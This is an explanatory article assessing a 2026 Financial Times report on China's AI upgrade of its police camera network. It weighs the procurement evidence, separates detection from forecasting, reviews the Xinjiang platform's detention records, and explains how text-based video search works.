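# Large language models and behaviour prediction in Chinese policing: the Financial Times report of May 2026

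## What did the Financial Times report in May 2026?

China has the largest surveillance camera network in the world. Local authorities installed most of it in the mid-2010s, and the police use it to identify people and vehicles, to reduce street crime and to suppress dissent. In late May 2026 the Financial Times published Eleanor Olcott's *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (2026). Olcott reported that local governments across the country are adding a newer generation of artificial intelligence to their cameras and servers, while Beijing pushes police forces towards "so-called predictive policing".

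She describes two main uses for the new equipment. An officer can type a description such as "a woman wearing a red hat" and get back the matching video. The software also monitors the video on its own and raises an alert at certain behaviours, including erratic driving, unauthorised entry, a growing crowd, and signs of a possible suicide, such as a person lingering near a bridge. Much of this analysis runs in the camera or on a nearby server. She adds that the upgrade is cheap compared with the first build and that it follows a 2024 directive from Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security. As a result, she writes, the state can follow people and study their behaviour with less human labour, and can "predict potential unrest in real time", which is the article's most consequential claim and the one with the least evidence.

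### The technology and the police who buy it

The older technology is computer vision, software that recognises people, objects and actions in images and video. Chinese police have used it for a decade, including for face recognition and number-plate scanning. China's security forces also publish more on it than on any other branch of AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed papers from Chinese police and military bodies and found far more work on computer vision than on language processing.

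The newer technology is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language. (A neural network is a program that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.) An LLM trained only on text cannot process images, so a search for a red hat needs a multimodal model, which handles text and images together and can match words to what a camera recorded. Hikvision, China's biggest video surveillance company, demonstrated one publicly at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Visitors to its stand asked a camera what kind of scene it was looking at and whether there was any safety risk. According to TMTPost's *Hikvision, Rewritten by AI* (2026), the camera then analysed the stand in real time and displayed its findings on a screen. The demonstration shows that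 the product exists, but not that police use it.

Predictive policing means using data to decide where or on whom police should act before an offence occurs. Police can pursue this aim with or without any of this technology. The aim is not new in China, and the Financial Times has reported on it before. In July 2017 the newspaper reported that CloudWalk, a facial recognition company, was helping police build a system to track people's movements and behaviour and assess their chances of committing a crime. *China utilizes AI technology to prevent crime* (Ma, 2017) openly repeated that report in the state-run China Daily. The main change between the Financial Times' 2017 and 2026 reports is in the software available to police.

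The Ministry of Public Security directs China's police, but city and county police departments, called public security bureaus, or other local offices buy most of their cameras. One example is the Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *Construction of the Shanghai Police Video and Image Basic Service Subsystem*, which sets out what the bureau wants from a supplier. It cites a ministry guide to "intelligent" police video and the bureau's own instructions, then describes a hardware project that will, among other things, link the city's system to the ministry's. Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei (2026) argue in *The Future of China’s Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American research institute RAND, that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out, and that AI platforms are a way of working around that problem.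 Outside observers therefore see a push from Beijing as scattered local purchases, which is why Olcott looked for purchase documents.

### What each claim rests on

The claim that local governments are buying is the best supported. Olcott read "more than a dozen" procurement documents and reports that budgets for 12 tenders ranged from just under Rmb1mn to about Rmb10mn per district. In one of her examples, Yaodu, a town in Sichuan province, set aside money for cameras with an "intelligent video analysis system" that detects abnormal behaviour and triggers alerts. In another, the police in Datong asked for a long list of Hikvision equipment, including cameras that register a person's gender, posture and clothing. As Olcott describes them, neither buyer asked for forecasts. She also cites a project in Yancheng, in Jiangsu province. The website AI Directory, in its summary of her article, describes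 the project as a platform for analysing several sources of data, including social media and camera footage. Anyone with access to the same documents could check these statements.

Olcott relies on people in the industry, nearly all of them unnamed, for her account of what the machines do in practice. A Hikvision executive told her that police no longer have to review footage by hand, and that the previous system could retrieve video automatically only if the officer already had a corresponding image. "Industry insiders" said that the first installations are in densely populated city districts, including zones around military facilities and government buildings. These people are well placed to know, but they also have something to sell, so some of their statements deserve more weight than others. A Hikvision salesperson's admission that some authorities balk at the price of new cameras is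 easy to believe because it doesn't help the company. Praise for the results in Hangzhou, Hikvision's home city, also comes from industry executives, and is harder to accept without confirmation from the customer. Olcott quotes no police officer who has used the equipment.

The two experts Olcott names discuss the surveillance system's purpose and direction. Minxin Pei, who studies Chinese governance and surveillance at Claremont McKenna College in California, calls the old system "reactive" and says it is poor at understanding the intentions of people whom the police are not already watching. He also says that recent street violence exposed its limits. His comments give a reason why Beijing would want something better, but leave open whether the new products can identify people's intentions at all. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation based in New York, told Olcott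 that the "philosophy" behind the system "is becoming more comprehensive". Her comment concerns what the state is trying to do and does not depend on whether any particular camera works.

Hikvision described its business more modestly. The company told the newspaper that its products "are designed to record the objective, real world", and that AI makes them more efficient by taking over routine tasks that people used to do by hand. It did not mention unrest or intentions in the statement. This account also calls for caution, since a company has every reason to choose mild words for a foreign newspaper. Other firms in the trade have made bolder claims to police buyers. At a conference covered in The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream*, one chief executive suggested that the company's software could use medical history, online shopping and smart home appliances to tell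 the police how a person lives, whom they know and even their frame of mind. Many high-ranking police officials with contracts to award were in the audience. The reporters found it hard to tell how many of the systems on show actually worked.

Olcott makes the remaining claims in the newspaper's own voice. She calls the upgrade China's most significant push in years to modernise its surveillance, which is a fair reading of her material, though she offers no measure of earlier pushes. She gives no source for the list of behaviours or for the prediction of unrest. The camera orders from Yaodu and Datong, as she describes them, do not require such prediction, and nobody she quotes claims to have seen it done. The Yancheng platform may be meant for something similar, but a plan to analyse social media and camera footage does not show that the platform can forecast unrest. Minister Wang Xiaohong's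 directive to move towards predictive policing comes closer, but it is evidence only of an ambition.

### Two meanings of "predict"

Olcott writes that the systems "are trained to predict and issue alerts for" the behaviours on her list. "Predict" here covers two different operations. One is detection, which means recognising something that is already happening, and the other is forecasting, which means estimating how likely an event is at a later time, in a given place or by a given person.

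Most of the alerts on the list detect something that is already happening. When the alert for erratic driving goes off, the car is already swerving, and when the alert for unauthorised entry goes off, somebody is already inside the fence. A crowd build-up is also visible on the screen, but counting the people in it does not show whether it will turn into what Chinese officials call a "mass incident", their term for protests, strikes, riots and other collective unrest. In the case of lingering by a bridge, the camera can recognise that a person has stayed in one spot for a while, but the idea that this person may be about to jump is a forecast. Olcott does not explain whether that forecast comes from something the software has learned, from the engineer who decided that lingering on bridges deserves an alert, or from the officer who receives it.

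Journalists who summarised the article resolved the ambiguity differently. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* describes the systems as "designed to detect" the same behaviours. *China uses AI to transform its surveillance system*, from the Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva, keeps "predict" but changes the crowd build-ups to "large unauthorized gatherings", which adds a legal judgement that cannot be made from camera footage alone.

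Chinese sources also often use the language of prediction loosely. A Chinese police academy has patented a method that feeds data from sound sensors, cameras and official reports into an AI system. According to *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (China Media Project, 2026), this is meant to give officers "advance warning", which the system sends when it detects the first signs of an incident. The warning comes before the incident grows or before anyone calls the police, but after the incident has begun. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji Jing, 2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, lists "predictive crime prevention" among the achievements of Chinese policing. Its examples include "predictive risk assessment models" against fraud, which look for patterns such as frequent video calls from unknown accounts. By the time such a pattern appears, a fraudster may already be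 deceiving the victim, even if no money has moved.

Early detection still matters, because a few minutes can decide whether an officer reaches the bridge in time. But detection and forecasting need different tests. To check a detector, one compares its alerts with the video and counts how often the crowd or the intruder was really there. Checking a forecast means waiting to see what happens, including in places where the system gave no warning. Police action makes the result harder to interpret. If officers disperse a group because of a warning and no protest follows, the record doesn't show whether they prevented one or none was coming. CloudWalk's 2017 scheme was a forecast in this sense, because it rated people on what they might do. Success at spotting swerving cars would not be evidence that such ratings are any good.

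Olcott's article gives no accuracy figures for either operation, such as the share of alerts that are correct (precision), the number of false alarms, or the number of real events the cameras miss. It cites no trial and describes no case in which an alert led the police to stop something. The only result anyone reports is the comment from Hangzhou, "It saves a lot of time". This is believable, but it is about police working hours, not the accuracy of the alerts.

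### What a tender can prove

A tender is a public document in which an authority invites bids to supply equipment or services. A typical example is *Sharp Eyes Project: Rental of 804 Street Video Surveillance Channels*, from the Jiading District Government Procurement Centre in Shanghai. It contains an invitation, rules for bidders, the buyer's requirements, the method for scoring bids, the text of the contract and a procedure for complaints. The buyer is the "urban operations" office of a single subdistrict, not the police, and it wants a complete neighbourhood camera service with networking and maintenance.

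Such a document shows who wants to buy, what they want and often how much they are prepared to pay. It is good evidence of intention, better than a speech, because it has a budget attached. It does not show that a supplier delivered the system, that anyone switched it on or that it works. Olcott reports that some local governments have delayed or missed payments on existing contracts. These documents also describe what buyers expect AI to do in the future. In the Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *Traffic Enforcement Management System (2026 Upgrade)*, the traffic police write that AI "will" play an important part in analysing and predicting accidents and will help them find risky spots in advance, which would be real forecasting.

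Having more documents does not solve this problem. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) drew on about 76,000 procurement notices issued between 2004 and May 2020, more than 6,000 times the number of tenders for which Olcott gives budgets. The analysts could describe in detail what officials were buying, but they still called the coordination of the equipment "partial at best" and its efficacy "uncertain".

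Twelve tenders is a small sample for judging how widespread the purchases are, and Olcott does not explain how she chose them, so nobody can work out from them what share of Chinese districts has begun to upgrade. The Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group in Washington, used more than 300,000 government and company procurement records for a study of digital surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong alone, as Tatlow and Feng (2026) report for Newsweek in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*. Twelve tenders from different places can still show that the upgrade is not confined to one showcase city, so "across China" is a reasonable phrase as long as it is not taken to mean everywhere in the country.

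The public record may also leave things out. Both of the Shanghai police documents use Latin initials in place of certain words. "JK" appears where the context calls for *jiankong*, surveillance. "FKWW", the first in a list of police tasks that the video system is to support, is probably *fankong weiwen*, counter-terrorism and "stability maintenance". The latter is the official phrase for keeping unrest down. If the police disguise these words even in papers they publish, the purchases most directly related to protest may be the hardest for journalists to find.

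## What could the older camera network do, and why did Beijing want to upgrade it?

Local governments are now upgrading cameras that were installed under a series of national campaigns. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* traces the nationwide build-up of video surveillance to Safe Cities, a programme that the Ministry of Public Security launched in 2003. Skynet grew out of it two years later and promised round-the-clock coverage of major districts, streets, schools and business centres, with 20 million cameras across 16 provinces and cities. Both programmes concentrated on urban areas. Sharp Eyes, the programme behind the Jiading tender, began in 2015 and extended coverage to the countryside. Nine party and state bodies issued the policy behind it, and the government wanted complete coverage of "key public spaces" by the end of 2020. The name alludes to a saying of Mao Zedong's that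 praised people for spying on one another. The programme also let residents watch local camera feeds, according to *The Xeuliang Project*, an analysis by the private intelligence company Grey Dynamics.

Prediction was already an official aim. ChinaFile found identically worded warnings in many government documents that an increasingly mobile population could "band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally". According to the documents, this made serious crimes and mass incidents harder to prevent, perceive and predict. Most of the equipment that local authorities then bought did simpler things than prediction.

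### From the camera to the police officer

The standard street camera was a networked high-definition model with a resolution of two to four megapixels, according to ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software*. It could do little analysis itself. Local servers gathered video from many cameras and sent it to a central data centre, where other computers processed and stored it. Storage was limited, and when Beijing's authorities planned a city-wide Sharp Eyes platform for about 200,000 cameras, they asked for footage to be kept for at least 30 days, and some of it for up to 90.

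Software in the data centre looked for faces and compared them with a list. A face recognition program turns each face into a set of numbers, calculates how similar that set is to the ones on file, and raises an alarm if the similarity passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the people on the list but also produces more false alarms about strangers who look like them. Police in Luchuan county, in Guangxi, wanted room for five blacklists, each with its own type of alarm. A party commission in the Xiaoshan district of Hangzhou bought a system in 2019 that could hold 999 lists, each with its own threshold.

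Number plates are easier because the software only has to read a few characters and look them up, so buyers asked for more elaborate functions. One district of Jinan wanted officers to receive a text message whenever a vehicle entered the area for the first time. The town of Shishan, in Guangdong, wanted software to detect suspiciously similar plates because criminals were altering digits with stickers. A notice from Liaoning province required cameras to recognise more than a hundred makes of car, with 97 percent certainty by day and 93 percent at night.

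When nothing matched, the video stayed in storage until somebody needed it. After a robbery, an officer with a picture of the suspect could search the system for similar faces, but an officer with only a witness's description had to watch the recordings. Some buyers also wanted a tool that would use several snapshots of a person to map their route.

Some buyers also wanted alerts about behaviour. Authorities in Zhejiang and Guangxi asked for cameras that would react when a person paced back and forth or when someone entered or left a particular area. Other notices listed an automatic alarm for an "abnormal crowd gathering". ChinaFile's collection ends in May 2020, so officials were seeking many of the capabilities described in the Financial Times article before Hikvision had put a language model in any of its products. The documents don't show how well the alerts worked.

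Face recognition was also less widespread than its reputation suggests. The number of notices announcing a winning bidder that used the phrase "human face" rose from one in 2009 to about 470 in 2019. But when Chongxin county in Gansu sought nearly 400 new cameras in 2019, it listed only five as suitable for face recognition, with three planned for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists. The software can, however, use footage from any camera with a sharp enough picture, so the number of specialised cameras understates what the police could do.

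### Thousands of buyers

ChinaFile found the roughly 76,000 notices for its study by searching the government's procurement records for keywords, including equipment names such as "facial recognition camera" and campaign names such as Sharp Eyes. About 22,000 of the notices announced who had won a contract. The buyers included more than 8,500 state and party offices. Public security bureaus made up about 65 percent of purchasers, followed by urban management offices, local governments and party commissions. According to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, authorities in 998 counties, a third of all counties in China, bought surveillance equipment in 2019 alone.

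The study called coordination partial mainly because thousands of offices had bought from different suppliers, at different times and for different campaigns. No single database held all the country's surveillance data, and the Ministry of Public Security and its branches ran at least six of their own. Even a sophisticated tracking system could lose its target at a county line. In its 2015 policy, Beijing complained of "inadequate overall planning" and of networks that did not follow common standards.

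Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cautioned in the same study against treating the system as mere chaos. She pointed to considerable standardisation and to projects that run for decades and improve step by step. Purchase notices partly support her view, as the number mentioning shared video platforms increased every year through 2019. But Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, who had documented purchases of equipment for linking police data, said she knew much less about whether anyone had linked it. The gaps were probably real in 2020 and slowly closing. They had not closed by 2026, when Olcott still listed "fragmented software platforms" among the old network's weaknesses, along with ageing hardware and limited AI.

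### Why estimates of the number of cameras differ

Most published totals come from one research firm, IHS Markit, whose own figures are inconsistent. TechNode's *China to have 626 million surveillance cameras within 3 years* (2017) reported the firm's estimate of 176 million cameras in 2016 and its forecast of 626 million by 2020. The firm later put the 2015 total at 210 million, which was higher than its earlier estimate for 2016. In 2019 it estimated that the world had 770 million cameras, about 54 percent of them in China, according to Security Today's *Study* (2019). That is roughly 416 million, so China would have needed another 210 million within about a year to meet the forecast. Chik's South China Morning Post article, *China Big Brother watching everywhere not quite yet report says*, gives a more cautious "at least 200 million".

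The forecast of 626 million cameras is still used as if it were a count. Comparitech, a product comparison website, divided it by China's population to get 439 cameras per 1,000 people, then applied that ratio to each city. The resulting figure for Shanghai, 12,825,589 cameras, looks exact but isn't based on a count of cameras there. Comparitech explains the method and says it chose it because of "wildly different estimates and old figures".

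The national totals also cover different things, and none shows how many cameras the police can watch. Skynet's 20 million were cameras in a state programme. IHS Markit also counted cameras in shops and other commercial premises, although city surveillance was the largest category in China, according to TelecomTV's *The US has a security camera penetration rate rivalling China's*. A shop's camera may have no connection to the police, but private and police cameras are hard to separate in China because local governments in several provinces have sought platforms that bring private video into police systems. One such plan, from Shawan county in Xinjiang, listed hotels, internet cafes, petrol stations and schools.

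### How well "reactive" describes it

Minxin Pei's word "reactive" fits this process because a face alarm can only alert police to someone they have already put on a list, and stored video is useful only after something has happened.

The older network was much better at tracing protesters than at stopping a protest before it began. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in the city of Urumqi, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and elsewhere protested against the government's Covid restrictions, in some of the most heavily filmed streets in the world. Within days, police were telephoning and visiting people who had taken part. The New York Times reported in December that officers had used phone location data, face recognition and informants to trace them. One man had covered his face but still got a call, because the police knew that his phone had been in the area.

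The cameras' contribution to any particular arrest is seldom clear. In February 2020 police detained Xu Zhiyong, a civil rights lawyer who had been in hiding for nearly two months. He had stopped using a mobile phone but sometimes went out to eat and exercise. Face recognition may have helped police find him, but Maya Wang told ChinaFile that finding definitive proof in such cases is "like trying to find a needle in the sea".

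Pei's description fits Chinese policing as a whole less well, because the police have tried to anticipate events for about two decades. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) describes how police chiefs agreed in 2004 to build an intelligence system to improve their analysis and assessments. The ministry then adopted "intelligence-led policing", a British model in which analysts' assessments decide where officers go and what they do. One Chinese analyst counted 28,000 people working in the new intelligence departments in 2015. In 2017 the country's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, briefed members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, on using AI to predict threats to social order.

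Local police wanted forecasts about individuals too. In 2017 the Xiangfang district bureau in Harbin sought software that would learn from old case files on terrorism and violence and then "classify and make predictions about all people". CloudWalk's rating scheme dates from the same year. Two counties in Gansu described a system that would give everyone it filmed a daily score, with points for entering an area for the first time, appearing in a "high-risk zone" or going in without coming out. These were requests and sales offers, and Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told ChinaFile that companies competing for such contracts probably overstate their products' accuracy.

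Hunan province offers somewhat better evidence of working software. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) examines a 2018 police handbook with screenshots of an app the provincial police used. An officer could follow a person's hotel check-ins, train journeys and flights, look up call and bank records, and receive a warning when a "high risk" individual arrived in the area. NetAskari's writers, who worked as journalists in China, found that police often located them surprisingly quickly. They also report that many officers lacked the training to enter data properly, which was a serious weakness.

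Most of these systems relied on records such as identity cards, phones, tickets and bank accounts, and cameras mainly added another record of where someone was and when. Even the Gansu score used only a person's movements, not what the person was doing on camera. So it's fair to call the video network reactive, although the databases alongside it were already meant for prediction.

### The Xinjiang platform

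Police in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, went furthest in using records to predict behaviour. They used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collects data about residents and sends officers the names of people it flags as suspicious. A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform. In March 2016 CETC had announced a contract for a program that would predict terrorism by gathering information on citizens' everyday behaviour and flagging unusual activity.

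The best account of how the platform worked is Human Rights Watch's 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app officers used to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The code showed what officers had to enter and which alerts they could receive. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the servers, so the central system remained "largely a black box".

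The platform collected data from cameras, checkpoints and "wifi sniffers", devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. It also drew on electricity use, visits to petrol stations and, apparently, parcel deliveries. Officials added more during home visits, including a person's height, blood type and political affiliation.

The system could issue an alert when someone used more electricity than normal, drove a car registered to another person, left their registered area, stayed abroad "too long" or had a relative with a new phone number. The app also prompted officers to record whether a person used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. Most of this behaviour was legal, and Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information against genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system.

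An officer then followed up the alert. If it was for high electricity use, the officer visited the person and chose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation or farming, or marked the case as suspicious because there was "no explanation". The officer also decided whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, officers could be told to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

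The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017) records the results of one week's alerts in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang, from 19 to 25 June 2017. The platform sent local authorities the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps. They placed 706 under criminal detention, put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were temporarily unable to detain 5,508. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the bulletin in 2019 as part of the China Cables leak. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, judged the leaked papers genuine. The Chinese government called them "pure fabrication and fake news" and described the camps as vocational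 training centres set up to prevent terrorism.

The bulletin also records how poor some of the data was. Some people on the list had moved away, others had phones registered under false names, and some of the identity documents in use belonged to dead people. The Party officials in charge told local authorities that people who were difficult to check were "risks within risks", so a faulty record could make a person more suspect rather than lead officials to doubt the list.

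Accounts differ on how advanced the platform was. ICIJ describes it as an AI system, and Mulvenon called it a "cybernetic brain". Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to run on simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate". Human Rights Watch's account deserves more weight here because it is based on the app's code, though the central computers may have done something more complicated.

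Neither the app nor the bulletin provides evidence that the platform could forecast violence. Responding to the leak, the Chinese government said that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist incident. But after detention on this scale, the lack of incidents cannot show that the platform had identified the dangerous people. Pei has a point here, even about Xinjiang. The platform did reach people whom nobody had been watching individually, but a person's electricity use is very weak evidence of what they intend to do.

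### The directive and the attacks

Olcott presents Wang Xiaohong's 2024 directive, which called for more advanced AI, as a response to a rise in street violence. She doesn't give the directive's title or the month it was issued.

The most likely candidate is Wang's speech to the country's police chiefs on 14 January 2024. According to a South China Morning Post report carried by The Star, he called for "new quality combat capacity", the first time he had used the phrase at a national meeting of provincial police chiefs. The phrase adapts Xi Jinping's economic slogan "new quality productive forces". The meeting decided that local forces would make more use of big data, and police departments then promised "preventive policing" and better prediction of risks. *Grasp the Essence, Integrating Innovation, Promote the Modernization of Public Security Work* (Ye, 2024), by an author at the Nanjing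 police, defines the new capacity with a formula of specialist skills, working mechanisms and big data.

The minister, the year and the aim all match Olcott's description, but the emphasis on AI is harder to find. The Star's report of the meeting mentions big data, and *China's police chief stresses modernization of public security work* (2024), a short English account from the state news agency Xinhua, mentions neither AI nor prediction. Olcott may therefore be referring to a more detailed order from later that year.

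If the January speech is the directive, it came before the notorious attacks of 2024, so they can't have prompted it. In June a man with a knife attacked a Japanese school bus in Suzhou and killed a Chinese woman who tried to stop him. In September another attacker fatally stabbed a Japanese schoolboy in Shenzhen. On 11 November a driver in Zhuhai rammed his car into people exercising at a sports centre, killing 35. Five days later a former student killed eight people at a college in Wuxi. Earlier violence might have prompted the speech, such as the stabbing of six people at a kindergarten in Guangdong in July 2023.

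However, the risks that the ministry named in early 2024 suggest other motives. They included phone scams, offshore gambling, political rumours and "disruptive and subversive activities by domestic and foreign hostile forces". The ministry did not list lone attackers, although the police chief of Jiangxi province did promise better management of mental health services. In March Wang's deputy Qi Yanjun, who is also Beijing's police chief, said the capital must remain free of large public gatherings.

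The attacks probably made an existing policy more urgent. The police said the Zhuhai driver was angry about his divorce settlement, which would not ordinarily put a man on a blacklist. After the attack, Xi told local governments to prevent such risks at their source and to resolve disputes in time. A camera network that recognises only known faces does little to help them do this, which may be what Pei meant when he said the violence had exposed the network's limits.

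In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, gave the police further reason to buy when it issued its "AI+" plan for spreading artificial intelligence through the economy and public services. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site, lists education, healthcare and entertainment among the plan's fields. The plan also covers public safety warnings and the maintenance of public order. It is general and does not require particular cameras, but local police can cite it when they ask for money.

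At a national conference on police science and technology on 22 December 2025, Wang called for work on "digital intelligence structures" and wider use of technology in practical policing, the financial news service Zhitong Caijing (智通財經, 2025) reported. He again said the aim was to strengthen the police's "new quality" capacity, a phrase he had introduced to the provincial police chiefs almost two years earlier.

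## How do police find footage by typing a description?

Text search works much like the face recognition in the older network, but starts from a sentence instead of a photograph. When an officer types "a woman wearing a red hat", the software turns the words into numbers and returns the video whose numbers are most similar.

### From fixed categories to free text

Simpler kinds of search already existed, so the Hikvision executive exaggerated slightly in telling Olcott that the previous system could search only with an image. Hikvision's *Livre blanc sur la technologie*, an undated white paper in French about the company's text search, lists playback by time, event, and person or vehicle. Hikvision had also developed Smart Search, which finds objects within a box the user draws on the picture, and AcuSearch, which finds more footage of an object after one click.

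Some cameras, including those Datong's police asked for, also label what they film, and an officer could use these labels to narrow a search. But engineers have to choose the labels in advance. If the labels cover coat colour but not hats, an officer cannot use them to find a red hat. The white paper similarly criticises older methods for being unable to interpret anything outside their fixed structure.

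Free-text search does not limit users to a preset list of categories. Hikvision's *AcuSeek NVRs for AI Video Search* gives the example "Person dragging a suitcase while smoking", which few engineers would have thought to make a category.

### How words and pictures become comparable

The usual design has two neural networks, a text encoder and an image encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that text and images with similar meanings have similar embeddings. *Cross-Resolution Semantic Transfer for Robust Text-to-Image Retrieval in Low-Resolution Surveillance* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for finding people in surveillance pictures. Its embeddings have 512 numbers each, and its two encoders come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021.

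The encoders learn from pictures paired with descriptions. In a training step with 64 pairs, for example, the program scores how well each description matches each picture. Only 64 of the 4,096 combinations are correct. The program then adjusts both encoders slightly so that the correct pairs score higher and the others lower. After many such steps, the encoders place the phrase "red hat" close to pictures of red hats, without anyone having written a rule for recognising them.

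Most of the processing happens before anyone searches. *ForeSea* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip company Qualcomm that follows each person through a recording and cuts out short clips of them. An encoder turns each clip into an embedding, and a database stores it with the camera's number, the time and the person's position in the picture. When someone types a query, the computer turns it into an embedding and compares it with the stored ones. Results can arrive in seconds because the computer doesn't have to play the video again.

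The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

s = (q · v) / (|q||v|)

Here q is the query's embedding and v is a clip's. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths, so that only their direction matters. In a simplified example where embeddings have just two numbers, the query is (0.6, 0.8), and clips A, B and C are (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0). All four have length 1, so the bottom line equals 1. Clip A scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Clip B scores 0.80 and clip C scores 0.60, so the system lists them in the order A, B, C.

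As in face recognition, the operator or manufacturer also has to set a threshold, and the system drops any clip that scores below it. Suppose clips A and C both show a woman in a red hat, but C was filmed at dusk, and clip B shows a woman with a red scarf over her hair.

| Threshold | Clips returned | Wrong clips | Missed clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | A | none | C |
| 0.70 | A, B | B | C |
| 0.50 | A, B, C | B | none |

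No threshold can separate the right clips from the wrong one, because the wrong clip scores higher than one of the right ones. Only a better encoder or a clearer picture would change that. Police looking for a lost child might choose a low threshold and accept many wrong clips, while an officer with only ten minutes might prefer a short list.

### What Hikvision has disclosed

Hikvision's AcuSeek is text-search software that runs on a network video recorder, a box that stores and analyses video from many cameras. It uses Guanlan, a family of models that Hikvision (2025) launched on 29 April 2025. Guanlan's bottom layer has general models for images, language and combinations of the two, the middle layer has models for particular industries, and the top layer has models for single tasks. Hikvision (2025) launched the recorder on 9 June, offering searches such as "white van" and "person walking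 a dog".

A diagram on Hikvision's product page shows an image encoder and a text encoder that learn from "massive image-text pairs", and the accompanying text describes a shared space for both kinds of data. According to the white paper, Hikvision shrank its large models to fit them on a recorder by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The recorder stores an embedding for each object it detects and compares it with the query by cosine similarity, with a threshold above 0.85.

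That threshold applies to a similarity score, which depends on the model that produces it, so it does not mean that a match is 85 percent certain. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows an example from SigLIP 2, a widely used Google model, in which the five highest-ranked pictures all score about 0.15. With Hikvision's threshold, that search would have returned nothing. Hikvision's encoders must therefore produce higher scores, or the company rescales them. The white paper mentions "adaptive" balancing of thresholds, so the figure may not be fixed.

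Accuracy is much harder to establish. Hikvision promises fewer false detections in its launch statement but gives no rate. Its American branch claims that AcuSeek cut searches from 45 minutes of manual review to under 10 seconds, according to *Hikvision introduces first AI NVR powered by large-scale language and video models*, but this measures speed. The trade magazine a&s China tried one of the company's text-search recorders with queries including "bicycle" and "puppy". Its report, *Product testing*, says relevant results appeared in seconds but doesn't give the number of wrong or missed clips.

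Chinese police probably use the same design, but this is also an inference. On its international pages, Hikvision suggests AcuSeek for factories, shopping malls, business parks and supermarkets. However, the a&s China review lists public security among the possible uses, and the search that Olcott describes works the same way for the user. The design is also common in the industry. Hikvision's rival Dahua sells a text search called WizSeek, which uses a multimodal model, according to Dahua's *What are Multimodal Models?*. American police type descriptions of people into a similar tool from the company Flock, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*.

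Users can type anything, so they can also search for things they shouldn't. The white paper describes a filter that blocks discriminatory terms and misuse of biometric data, and a log of every search on the device. It does not specify whether versions for the Chinese police have the same filter.

### Which part is a language model?

Olcott attributes text search to "the integration of LLMs into devices". Hikvision's usage doesn't clarify what "LLM" means here, because one of its pages uses it for "Large Multimodal Model".

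The text encoder in such a model processes language, but it produces an embedding and cannot write a reply. The one Qian and colleagues used is related to LLMs but small, with 12 layers and a limit of 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some newer encoders were developed from LLMs, so the distinction is not sharp. Hikvision doesn't say which kind it uses.

The name fits better when the software has to work out what a request means. In September 2025 Hikvision (2025) added AcuSeek to two of its video management platforms, where a user can request red vehicles that left by the East Gate in the last five days. Matching embeddings can find the red vehicles, but a picture doesn't show which of them left in the last five days. Hikvision's *What makes AcuSeek AI-enabled text search on Hik-Connect 6 smart and secure?* explains that an "AI Agent" on Amazon's cloud servers extracts the time, place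 and camera from the request. The recorder receives only these details and the search terms, and does the visual matching itself. Interpreting requests like this is typical work for an LLM, although Hikvision doesn't call the agent one. Chinese police would presumably need a version that runs on their own servers.

A larger model can also check the results. *Heterogeneous Vision-Language Ensemble with Disagreement-Aware Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Retrieval* (Vu, Tran Thi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first ranks pictures by their embeddings. If different versions of the system produce different best matches, it sends the query and the leading candidates to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which processes the words and pictures together. This is more precise than comparing two finished embeddings, but too slow and expensive to do for every picture in a large archive.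 So Olcott is right that AI models made it possible to search by sentence, but these searches depend on the multimodal model, and an LLM in the strict sense is optional.

### How often the search succeeds

Qian and colleagues tested their system on CUHK-PEDES, a standard collection of pictures of pedestrians with written descriptions. With sharp pictures, the system ranked the right person first for 74.1 percent of the descriptions and in the top ten for 93.8 percent. The researchers then shrank the pictures to 32 by 16 pixels to imitate people far from the camera. The share ranked first fell to 61.8 percent, while that of a comparison system without their improvements fell from 73.3 to 55.8 percent. When they added blur, compression, poor light and noise, their system ranked the right person first for 57.0 percent of the descriptions.

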